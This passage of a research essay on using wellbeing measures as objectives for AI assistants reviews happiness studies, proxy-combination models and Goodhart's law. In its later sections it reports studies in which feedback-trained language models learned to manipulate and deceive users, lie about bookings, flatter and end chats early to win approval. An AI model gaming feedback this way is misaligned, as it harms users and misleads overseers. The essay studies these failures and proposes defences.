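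return on flourishing = (flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) ÷ resources invested

Approval requires more than a good total. No dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must remain acceptable under different weights. In an invented example, a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the proposed rules the company would have to redesign the jobs before going further.

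These safeguards are the best part of the proposal because they stop a gain in output from offsetting a loss elsewhere. The formula is weaker because it only compares results before and after. In the Flourish trial, it would have credited the app with the whole fall in loneliness, including the part that would have happened anyway. Ruan and colleagues' approval rules do require a proper comparison, and their example has one, since some business units adopt the system later than others.

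Administrative records are also ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in sickness absence may mean that working conditions have worsened or that people find it easier to take time off. Campbell's law is a further concern, because managers who have to keep absence down can pressure sick employees to come in. Independent surveys could reveal this, as they did with crime. But Ruan and colleagues add records because surveys are too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly, so in practice there might often be no survey to check the records against.

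Nobody has tried the framework in the field, and its weights are not based on data. The paper says the framework isn't ready to serve as a reward function for AI, although it also sketches an objective for AI systems that adds flourishing to profit. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist for auditing a company's use of AI than as a training signal.

### From a population to one person

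If an assistant raised the life satisfaction of a million British users by 0.1 points each, the average for Britain's roughly 55 million adults would rise by less than 0.002 points. The national survey reaches about 158,000 people a year, according to the Happier Lives Institute, and has a sampling error of around 0.005 points even if the sample is perfectly random. A change this small, whether a benefit or a harm, would be undetectable in the survey.

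Patterns across groups can also be misleading about individuals. The sociologist William Robinson analyzed the 1930 American census and found that states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was +0.12. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

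National figures can give an assistant a starting estimate for a user it knows nothing about. If people who live near their families are more satisfied on average, the assistant has a mild reason to take a user's wish to move home seriously. But the average includes people who moved back and regretted it, and it doesn't show whether she would be one of them. The figures also can't show how her decision turned out, because one person's choice is too small to change them noticeably.

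## Where the kinds of evidence agree, and how to combine them

An assistant can't determine from any single kind of evidence whether moving home would benefit the user with the well-paid job, so combining several kinds is a natural approach. Whether that helps depends on how often they agree and why.

### Would people choose what they think would make them happier?

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 Americans pairs of imaginary options. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and the second paid $140,000 and left time for six. They asked people which option they would choose, and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most respondents answered both questions. Both answers rest on the same beliefs about the future, so a mistaken forecast can't explain a difference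 between them, though it might explain the difference in the Facebook experiments.

The two answers matched 83% of the time. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers conflicted, but conflicts were more common in the kinds of decisions students considered important. For example, 35% of students expected to be happier following their interests but would choose a more practical career, while only 3% said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In one of these, which was close to the user's dilemma, 14% of patients in a Denver waiting room thought they would be happier near their friends but would take the better-paid option, compared with 2% who said the reverse.

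Careless answers alone are unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern. Asking the same people both questions may have widened the average gap between choices and predictions by encouraging them to draw a contrast. The gap was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and still 7.4 when different people answered each question.

An economist who defines welfare by choice would conclude that questions about happiness leave out some of what people want, and the students' answers support this. Expected happiness predicted their choices best by far, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped predict them. A psychologist who equates wellbeing with feeling good would conclude that people give too much weight to salary and status when they choose. Benjamin and colleagues don't take a side. Only 7% of the students said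 that any conflicts between their choices and their expected happiness were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

### Pleasant places and satisfied people

People will accept lower pay or more expensive housing to live in a pleasant place, so economists can use wages and house prices to estimate how much people value its sunshine or clean air. One study ranked the 50 American states this way, without asking anyone how they felt. Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*, later compared that ranking with the life satisfaction of about 1.3 million Americans surveyed between 2005 and 2008. They adjusted for income, age, education, marital status and other characteristics to compare similar people in different states.

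The correlation was 0.6, and New York came last on both measures. Oswald and Wu conclude that survey answers contain genuine information about the quality of people's lives. This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two survey questions, because a respondent's mood or politeness has no obvious effect on house prices.

But the differences between states were tiny. Louisiana, the most satisfied, was 0.12 points above New York on a four-point scale. The ranking also depends on people's choices about where to live and work, so if people everywhere overrate sunshine, the ranking will give sunshine too much weight.

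### Income, life evaluation and daily feelings

Researchers have mainly used income to test whether life evaluations and daily feelings agree. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses from Americans. Respondents rated their lives on the ladder from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness for much of the previous day. Ladder scores correlated with the measures of feeling at less than 0.31. Ladder scores kept rising with the logarithm of income, while feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year.

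Other circumstances also had different links with the two measures. The table compares each with the link for higher income, which here means roughly a fourfold difference:

| Circumstance | Pleasant feelings yesterday | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1 | 1 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Caring for an adult relative or friend | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
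| Yesterday spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

The user's salary would roughly make up for days spent alone in her ladder score, but would not come close to doing so in her daily feelings. The table probably exaggerates this contrast, because people reported headaches and solitude for the same day as their feelings. It also shows only associations, so some people may have been alone because they felt low.

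Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, challenged the plateau in daily feelings. His experience-sampling study collected about 1.7 million smartphone reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who rated how they felt on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Feelings improved with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Income still correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary feelings (0.09).

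The two camps then worked together, with a third psychologist as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, traced much of the conflict to the yes-or-no questions in the 2010 study. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions in effect measured unhappiness and couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Similarly, a dementia test that most healthy people pass can detect impairment but can't rank the healthy.

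When Killingsworth and colleagues reanalysed the phone data, they found a plateau only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Their happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or depression. But Arslan (2024) objects in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that they took the threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Arslan reanalysed the data without a fixed threshold and found no strong evidence of a plateau even among the unhappiest.

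Comparisons between countries had the same problem. In the Gallup World Poll, national income correlated at 0.78 with life satisfaction but only 0.29 with pleasant feelings, which the poll measured with yes-or-no questions. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) used questions with four possible answers in 33 European countries and found that national income was linked to both emotional wellbeing and life satisfaction.

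A learner that had compared only the older measures would have concluded that money improves people's opinions of their lives but not how they feel day to day. Much of that contrast came from the response scales. The links between income and wellbeing are also small. In the phone data, median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

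### Separating the construct from the method

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this kind of confusion. Researchers measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and put the correlations between all the measures in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs by the same method.

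Suppose researchers ask people to rate their own life satisfaction and health, and ask their friends to rate them on both. People's ratings of their own satisfaction should correlate more strongly with their friends' ratings of it than with their own ratings of their health. If they don't, the ratings may mostly reflect habits of answering, such as choosing high numbers for everything.

Stress fails a rough version of the test based on published figures. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, reported stress correlated at 0.52 with reported sadness and worry, which are different constructs measured by the same method. Perceived stress and hair cortisol, supposedly two measures of one construct, correlated at −0.04 in the Chinese study described earlier. Cortisol may not track the stress people feel, or people who report one bad feeling may tend to report them all. Friends' ratings do better. They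 correlate at 0.42 with people's ratings of their own wellbeing, which is higher than the correlation between the ladder and daily feelings. A proper test would take every correlation from the same people.

Two measures of wellbeing can agree because they share a method. Killingsworth points out that when people sum up how they felt yesterday, they make a judgement much like the one they make when they evaluate their lives. Life evaluations may therefore agree more closely with remembered feelings than with feelings reported as they happen.

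Measures of supposedly different constructs are sometimes hard to separate. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite evidence that a short depression questionnaire correlated at −0.75 with a separate measure of emotional wellbeing taken on another occasion, and that the two failed a standard test of whether they are distinct. They take this to support using some of the depression questions to measure emotional wellbeing. That is reasonable for comparing countries, but an assistant that used both measures shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

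### Combining proxies with a latent-variable model

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that researchers estimate from its apparent effects. The simplest model with one latent variable assumes that

proxy = *λ* × wellbeing + error

where all the proxies and wellbeing have a standard deviation of 1, and *λ* is the correlation between the proxy and wellbeing. If the errors of different proxies are unrelated, the correlation between proxies 1 and 2 is *λ*₁*λ*₂. With three proxies, the learner can then work out each *λ* from the correlations *r* between them:

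*λ*₁² = *r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ ÷ *r*₂₃

Suppose life satisfaction answers correlate at 0.48 with friends' ratings and at 0.56 with mood diaries, and the ratings and diaries correlate at 0.42. For life satisfaction, *λ*² is 0.64, so *λ* is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for friends' ratings and 0.7 for diaries. The best estimate of wellbeing would then give life satisfaction about 2.4 times as much weight as friends' ratings.

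The learner never observes wellbeing in this calculation. It treats whatever the proxies have in common as wellbeing, which is a mistake if they also share errors. Suppose instead that

proxy = wellbeing + shared error + separate error

with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Each proxy has a total variance of 2, so its correlation with wellbeing is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. Averaging *n* such proxies shrinks the separate error but leaves the shared error untouched:

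correlation of the average with wellbeing = 1 ÷ √(1.5 + 0.5/*n*)

| Proxies averaged | True correlation with wellbeing | Correlation the learner infers if it assumes unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The proxies correlate with one another at 0.75, but a third of what they share is error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. As the learner adds more proxies, its confidence approaches certainty, but the true correlation between the combined proxies and wellbeing never exceeds 0.82.

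Adding a different kind of proxy helps far more than adding more of the same kind. If the learner has one of these proxies and adds an equally noisy one with unrelated errors, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.82 with wellbeing, which is as high as it could get by averaging an unlimited number of proxies of the original kind. If the user has already answered one question about her life in a chat, her mood and her politeness towards the assistant will probably affect her answers to five more questions in the same way. A record of how often she saw her friends that month may be a rougher measure, but its errors probably have other causes.

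Some errors, such as the false belief of the user whose colleagues only pretend to admire her, affect almost every proxy. Choices and predicted happiness can also agree while both are wrong. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues found an 83% match between them, but it compared two judgements by the same person, and both will be wrong if that person is mistaken about what life near friends would be like.

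### Treating every signal as a choice

A latent-variable model doesn't explain how wellbeing produces each signal. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a single explanation for the signals people give to robots by treating each one as a noisy choice. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that she preferred it to stop. An untrodden carpet is evidence too, because people could have walked on it and apparently avoided it.

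If *r* is the reward function that describes what the person wants, the probability that she gives signal *c* is

P(*c* given *r*) = e^(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) ÷ the sum of the same expression over every signal she could have given

Here *ψ* translates a signal into the behaviour or outcome it stands for, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random. To combine signals of different kinds, the learner multiplies their probabilities.

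Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to leaving her job being better for the user by one unit and to staying being better by one unit. The user then resigns, gives a thumbs-up to a message supporting her decision, and later says she is glad. With *β* = 1 for each signal, the probability that leaving was better rises from 50% to 73% after the first signal, 88% after the second, and 95% after the third.

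This calculation requires several assumptions:

- The assistant must know what else she could have done. If she never learned that her employer allowed remote work, her resignation doesn't show that she would have rejected it.
- It must know what each signal stands for. A thumbs-up might mean that she likes the plan, the tone of the message or the assistant. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so the same click can follow good advice and merely better advice than usual.
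- It must know how reliable she is in each setting. If she clicks thumbs-up on everything, *β* for that signal should be close to zero.
- The signals must be independent once her preferences are known. If all three came from relief at escaping one dreadful manager, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and the probability should stay nearer to 73%.

The last condition is the problem of shared error again, and the others are versions of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

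Jeon and colleagues' approach works well for choices and for comparisons between answers. An answer of 7 to the life satisfaction question is harder to fit in, because she isn't choosing a 7 in order to bring anything about, so the assistant would need a model of her reporting function. They accept that the method won't cover every signal, and a heartbeat, for example, isn't a choice.

Its main advantage is that the assistant has to state its assumptions, and can then work out which question would teach it most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations of good behaviour were most informative at first, and comparisons between two options became more useful later. An assistant might begin with how the user already spends her time, then ask about particular trade-offs.

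### Who decides the weights?

Suppose the assistant has solved all these problems and knows exactly how the user would feel and what she wants. Compared with staying, leaving would improve her daily feelings by 2 units. But she cares most about her career, even after full reflection, so leaving would satisfy her desires less, by 3 units. If *w* is the weight on feelings, then

benefit of leaving = 2*w* − 3(1 − *w*)

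which is positive only if *w* is more than 0.6. A hedonist sets *w* at 1 and a desire theorist sets it at 0. They agree about everything she will feel and choose, so no further observation of her could show which of them is right.

Statistical software will still produce weights, but in a latent-variable model they depend on which measures are included. Mood questions are easy to ask, so a company might collect ten of them and only two records of choices. The common factor would then probably resemble mood, because answers to mood questions tend to agree with one another. The company would have moved towards a hedonist view of wellbeing without anyone arguing for it.

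One option is for a company to choose a theory of wellbeing openly and weigh its evidence accordingly. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, note that happiness questions may suit a hedonist view, while life satisfaction questions may suit the view that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences. In the 2012 survey, Denver respondents' choices conflicted with their predicted life satisfaction in 11% of cases and with their predicted happiness in 17%, which is some support for linking life satisfaction to preferences. A company that aims to satisfy preferences should give most weight to choices people make repeatedly, with high stakes, good feedback and little temptation. A hedonist company would rely mainly on feelings people report as they happen. Either company will make systematic errors if its theory is false.

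A company could instead divide its confidence between theories and calculate an expected benefit. With 60% confidence in hedonism and 40% in desire theory, the user's expected benefit from leaving is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. But this assumes that a unit of pleasant feeling matters as much under hedonism as a unit of satisfied desire does under desire theory. If the unit of satisfied desire matters slightly more, she should stay, and if it matters slightly less, she should leave. Philosophers don't agree on how to compare the two units. Some would rescale the theories so that the values they assign to a set of options are equally spread out, but then the answer depends on which options are in the set.

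It is safer for the assistant to act confidently only where the plausible theories agree, and to tell the user when they don't. This doesn't require an exchange rate between theories, but it gives the assistant little guidance in the hardest decisions.

The remaining option is to let the user set the weights, as in the preference-weighted indices discussed earlier. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes using self-reports to describe the mental states that each option produces, and choices to reveal which combinations of states people prefer. One reason to separate the two is that choosing can change how an outcome feels. In the paper's example, Norma would like someone else to decide that she gets all of a sum of money, but she would feel responsible if she chose that herself, so she splits the money equally. An observer who saw only her choices would wrongly conclude that she likes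 the equal split best. However, because the paper's method describes options by mental states, it would miss the harm of a deception that the user never discovers.

Letting people set their own weights isn't neutral between theories either. A desire theorist will welcome it, while a hedonist will say that the user can be wrong about how much her feelings matter. She may also have more than one set of weights. Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents both which option they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose, and the answers differed in 28% of cases. If the user would stay for the salary but wishes she would leave, the assistant still has to decide which answer to follow.

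## What happens when a learner optimises the measure

The evidence that a wellbeing score is valid comes from people whose scores nobody was trying to raise. Even if the user and her assistant agree on the weights, the link between score and wellbeing may break once the assistant starts acting to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This became known as Goodhart's law.

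Goodhart's law applies even when intentions are good. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a well-meaning platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because guests have emptied it, though some of them hoped the host would take it away.

### Four ways a score can rise without wellbeing

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures of optimised measures by cause. For a wellbeing score, the main causes are noise, omission, extrapolation and the learner's influence on the person who reports.

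**Noise.** An option can score highly because it is good or because its score contains a lucky error. Suppose that score = wellbeing + error, where wellbeing and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected wellbeing above average = score above average × variance of wellbeing ÷ (variance of wellbeing + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 above average is probably only about 2 better. Picking the top scorer still helps, but by less than the difference in scores. A learner that knows the variances can correct for this error, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

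Rare, large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of optimising a measure depends on how often extreme errors occur, and that over-optimising can be useless or even harmful. Suppose wellbeing is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and scores are accurate except that one option in a thousand scores 10 points too high. Only about one option in 3.5 million is truly more than 5 points above average, so nearly every option that scores that high does so because of an error. These options are on average no better than a random pick, and they are worse if whatever causes the error also hurts people.

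If a score omits part of a user's wellbeing, it can rise while she becomes worse off. Suppose an extra evening of paid work raises her score by 1 but reduces her friendship, which the score leaves out, by 3 units. Each such evening leaves her 2 units worse off overall.

**Extrapolation.** Suppose seeing friends on *x* evenings a week benefits a person by *x* − 0.1*x*². People who see friends once or twice a week get benefits of 0.9 and 1.6, or roughly 0.8 per evening. A learner that extends this straight line to seven evenings predicts a benefit of 5.6. The true benefit is 2.1, which is less than the 2.5 from five evenings.

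**Influence.** Suppose a learner can spend each unit of effort either helping a person, which raises her wellbeing and her report of it by 1 each, or influencing her answer, which raises the report alone by 2. With ten units, helping her adds 10 to both, while influencing her answer adds 20 to the report and nothing to her wellbeing. A learner that maximises the report therefore puts all ten units into influencing her answer, even if reports had tracked wellbeing perfectly until then. If influencing her answer raised the report by only 0.9 per unit, the same learner would put all ten into helping her, because it chooses whichever option raises the report most per unit of effort.

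### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete objectives. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another.

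Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which stands for limited attention and screen space. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each:

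| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and community wellbeing (each) | Score the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but total value peaks at 20 and ends below its starting point. The early improvement is real, so a company that checked the system only early on would have good reason to continue.

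According to the theorem, a robot that optimises an incomplete objective for long enough will push total value below any level one cares to name, if two conditions hold:

- Every extreme state is either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, it is enough that each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and community wellbeing stop at zero, which limits the loss.

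The result holds whichever attributes the designers include and however the robot optimises. Real lives probably don't satisfy the second condition for every level, since a person can't have fewer than zero friends. But having no friends or ruined health is bad enough that the theorem is still a useful warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a properly weighted score can rise only if the person gains. This is hard because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The other is to keep updating the objective. At each step, the designers choose the attributes for which extra resources would currently benefit the person most, and the robot improves them a little before the designers choose again. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. In their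 model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

Both remedies require someone to know how much the person values things the objective leaves out. Benjamin and colleagues' trade-off questions provide this kind of information for small changes, so an assistant could ask the user a few every month and adjust. However, the theorem assumes that the user's values stay fixed while the robot works, and an assistant that talks to her every day may change them.

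### Which of a person's preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who evaluates the AI's actions according to her current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change all three.

In one example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Showing him three is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

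Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when he meets the system, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to doubt. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

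Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts:

| The AI maximises satisfaction as judged by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to change her early so that she is easier to satisfy later |
| The person she ends up as | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person she was at the start | It can lock in her old views or, as with Derek, make her miserable |
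| The person she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her change for the better |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on how she changes | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person at the next step only | It still rewards clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One privileged version of her | Someone has to decide which version is right |
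| Every version of her, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often no action qualifies except doing nothing |

Each rule either permits influence that people would object to or rules out useful help. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people, so a ban on influence would rule out much of what they do. Designers can't tell good influence from bad using the numbers alone, because Bob's numbers could equally be those of someone who hates the first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to judge which changes are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which changes are legitimate.

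An assistant trained on the future satisfaction of the user with the well-paid job has two ways to raise her answer from 5 to 7. It can help her find work near her friends, or it can try to persuade her that every job is like hers and that friends drift apart anyway, and she may sincerely thank the assistant if she comes to believe this.

### What training on feedback has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. Some of these users approved of bad answers, such as encouragement of a harmful habit or a false claim that a booking had gone through. Within a few rounds, a model that had behaved well almost everywhere learned to give such answers. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise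 those users from context and treated everyone else normally.

The usual safeguards did not reliably help. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did not change its harmful behaviour much. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. In its written reasoning, the trained model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

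The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some scenarios were unrealistic. But they argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real people reward harmful answers.

Meta ran a milder experiment on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message. The researchers chose hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or roughly three more per 10,000 messages, since users react to only about one message in a thousand. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

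The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye after a pleasant chat, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a chat pleasant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length and training produces longer answers that are no better.

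Competition may add to the pressure to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

However, human approval does not always favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three large collections of human comparisons to see whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. When users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for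 comparing models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured disagreement.

So the danger depends on whom a company asks and how. A weak average preference is only partly reassuring, because an optimiser can exploit the cases where the preference is strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points when 14 models received a profile of the user just before a question. An assistant needs such knowledge to weigh what matters to one person, but it may also make the assistant more sycophantic.

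### Which signals are easiest to raise without helping

This section ranks the six kinds of evidence by how easily an assistant can raise the signal without benefiting the user, starting with the easiest. The ranking is a judgement, because no study has compared all six under optimisation.

| Evidence | A cheap way to raise it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and usage records | Flatter her, or make the chat hard to leave | Very little, because she reacts before she sees any results |
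| Stated preferences | Describe the options selectively | She may know more about them than the assistant tells her |
| Choices | Persuade her | Large choices cost her time and money |
| Bodily signals | Make her laugh, or steer her away from anything stressful | Lasting changes require her to live differently |
| Self-reports to an outsider | Lower her standards, or mislead her about her life | Her daily experience may contradict what the assistant tells her |
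| Institutional indicators | Push her to earn more at the expense of everything else | She has to earn the money, and other bodies keep the records |

Choices rank as easier to raise than self-reports because most people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed an AI's advice, but the advice didn't raise their reported wellbeing. Self-reports would rank among the easiest to raise if the assistant collected them, since it could ask when the user was in a good mood. Institutional indicators would also become easier to raise if the AI system kept the records, as Campbell's law would predict.

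A signal that is hard to fake isn't necessarily a good target. Income is hard to fake but leaves out most of what matters to the user. An assistant that maximised it could sacrifice those other things and leave the user worse off overall, which is the problem described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

### Defences

**Held-out measures.** A company can keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. If the trained score rises and the held-out one doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, as when the household crime survey showed that the police figures were misleading. The held-out measure should be of a different kind from the trained one, or the same trick may raise both. It also becomes less reliable as the company uses it to choose between versions. If a company picks the best of 20 equally good versions by their held-out scores, the winner's score will be about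 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

Averages can also miss concentrated harm. If an assistant lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by one SD and doesn't affect the others, the average falls by only 0.02 SD. A company would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. It would do better to look separately at users who seem vulnerable, and to read conversations from the training data, as Williams and colleagues recommend.

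**Delayed follow-up.** Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants on feedback from a language model. For one, the language model judged the conversation immediately. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people:

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
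|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row would have had no reason to worry. This is good evidence for waiting before asking for feedback, at least when people find out what they got. A shopper soon learns whether a television has the right resolution, but the user may never learn how her life would have gone in the other job. Waiting also doesn't help if the assistant has changed what she wants, because she answers the follow-up after it has influenced her.

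**Randomised audits.** An outside body could randomly assign some users to a different version of the assistant, or to none, and measure their wellbeing later. This would reveal losses that chat logs omit, such as conversations with friends that never took place. But the assistant may have changed how people answer, and randomisation can't separate that from a change in their wellbeing. In the example with ten units of effort, a perfect trial would show a 20-point gain in reported wellbeing. An audit therefore also needs evidence that is harder for the assistant to influence, such as friends' ratings or a count of evenings spent with other people.

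Developers can limit optimisation by giving a doubtful signal less weight, stopping training early or penalising large changes to the model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several such proposals. In Meta's test, a model trained with a third of the weight on hearts still received 9.7% more of them, while its helpfulness score fell 4% and it showed no obvious tricks.

Limiting optimisation works well against omission and extrapolation. In the recommender example, stopping halfway would have given the best result, though the score doesn't show when to stop. Limits do little against influence, because an optimiser with five units of effort instead of ten still spends all of them on the user's answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also warns against extrapolating from its own models, which were far less capable than current ones and too weak to manipulate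 a reward deliberately.

A learner that is uncertain about its objective can treat a high score as evidence of wellbeing instead of as the goal. Suppose it can spend each unit of effort in one of two ways. The first is known to raise a person's wellbeing by 1. The second raises her reported wellbeing by 2, and the learner believes with probability *p* that it also raises her actual wellbeing by 2, and otherwise does nothing for her. The expected benefit of the second is 2*p*, so the learner will choose the first whenever *p* is below one-half.

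This protects her only if the learner's estimate of *p* is sound. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the learner can't get a sound estimate from her behaviour alone. Training could also distort the estimate, as it distorted the model's written reasoning in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

The assistant could ask her in advance which changes in herself she would welcome. She might want to stop dreading Mondays if she had found better work, but not if she had stopped expecting anything from it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models should let people express such preferences. But she would be answering as she is now, and she may be wrong about which changes she will later be glad of.
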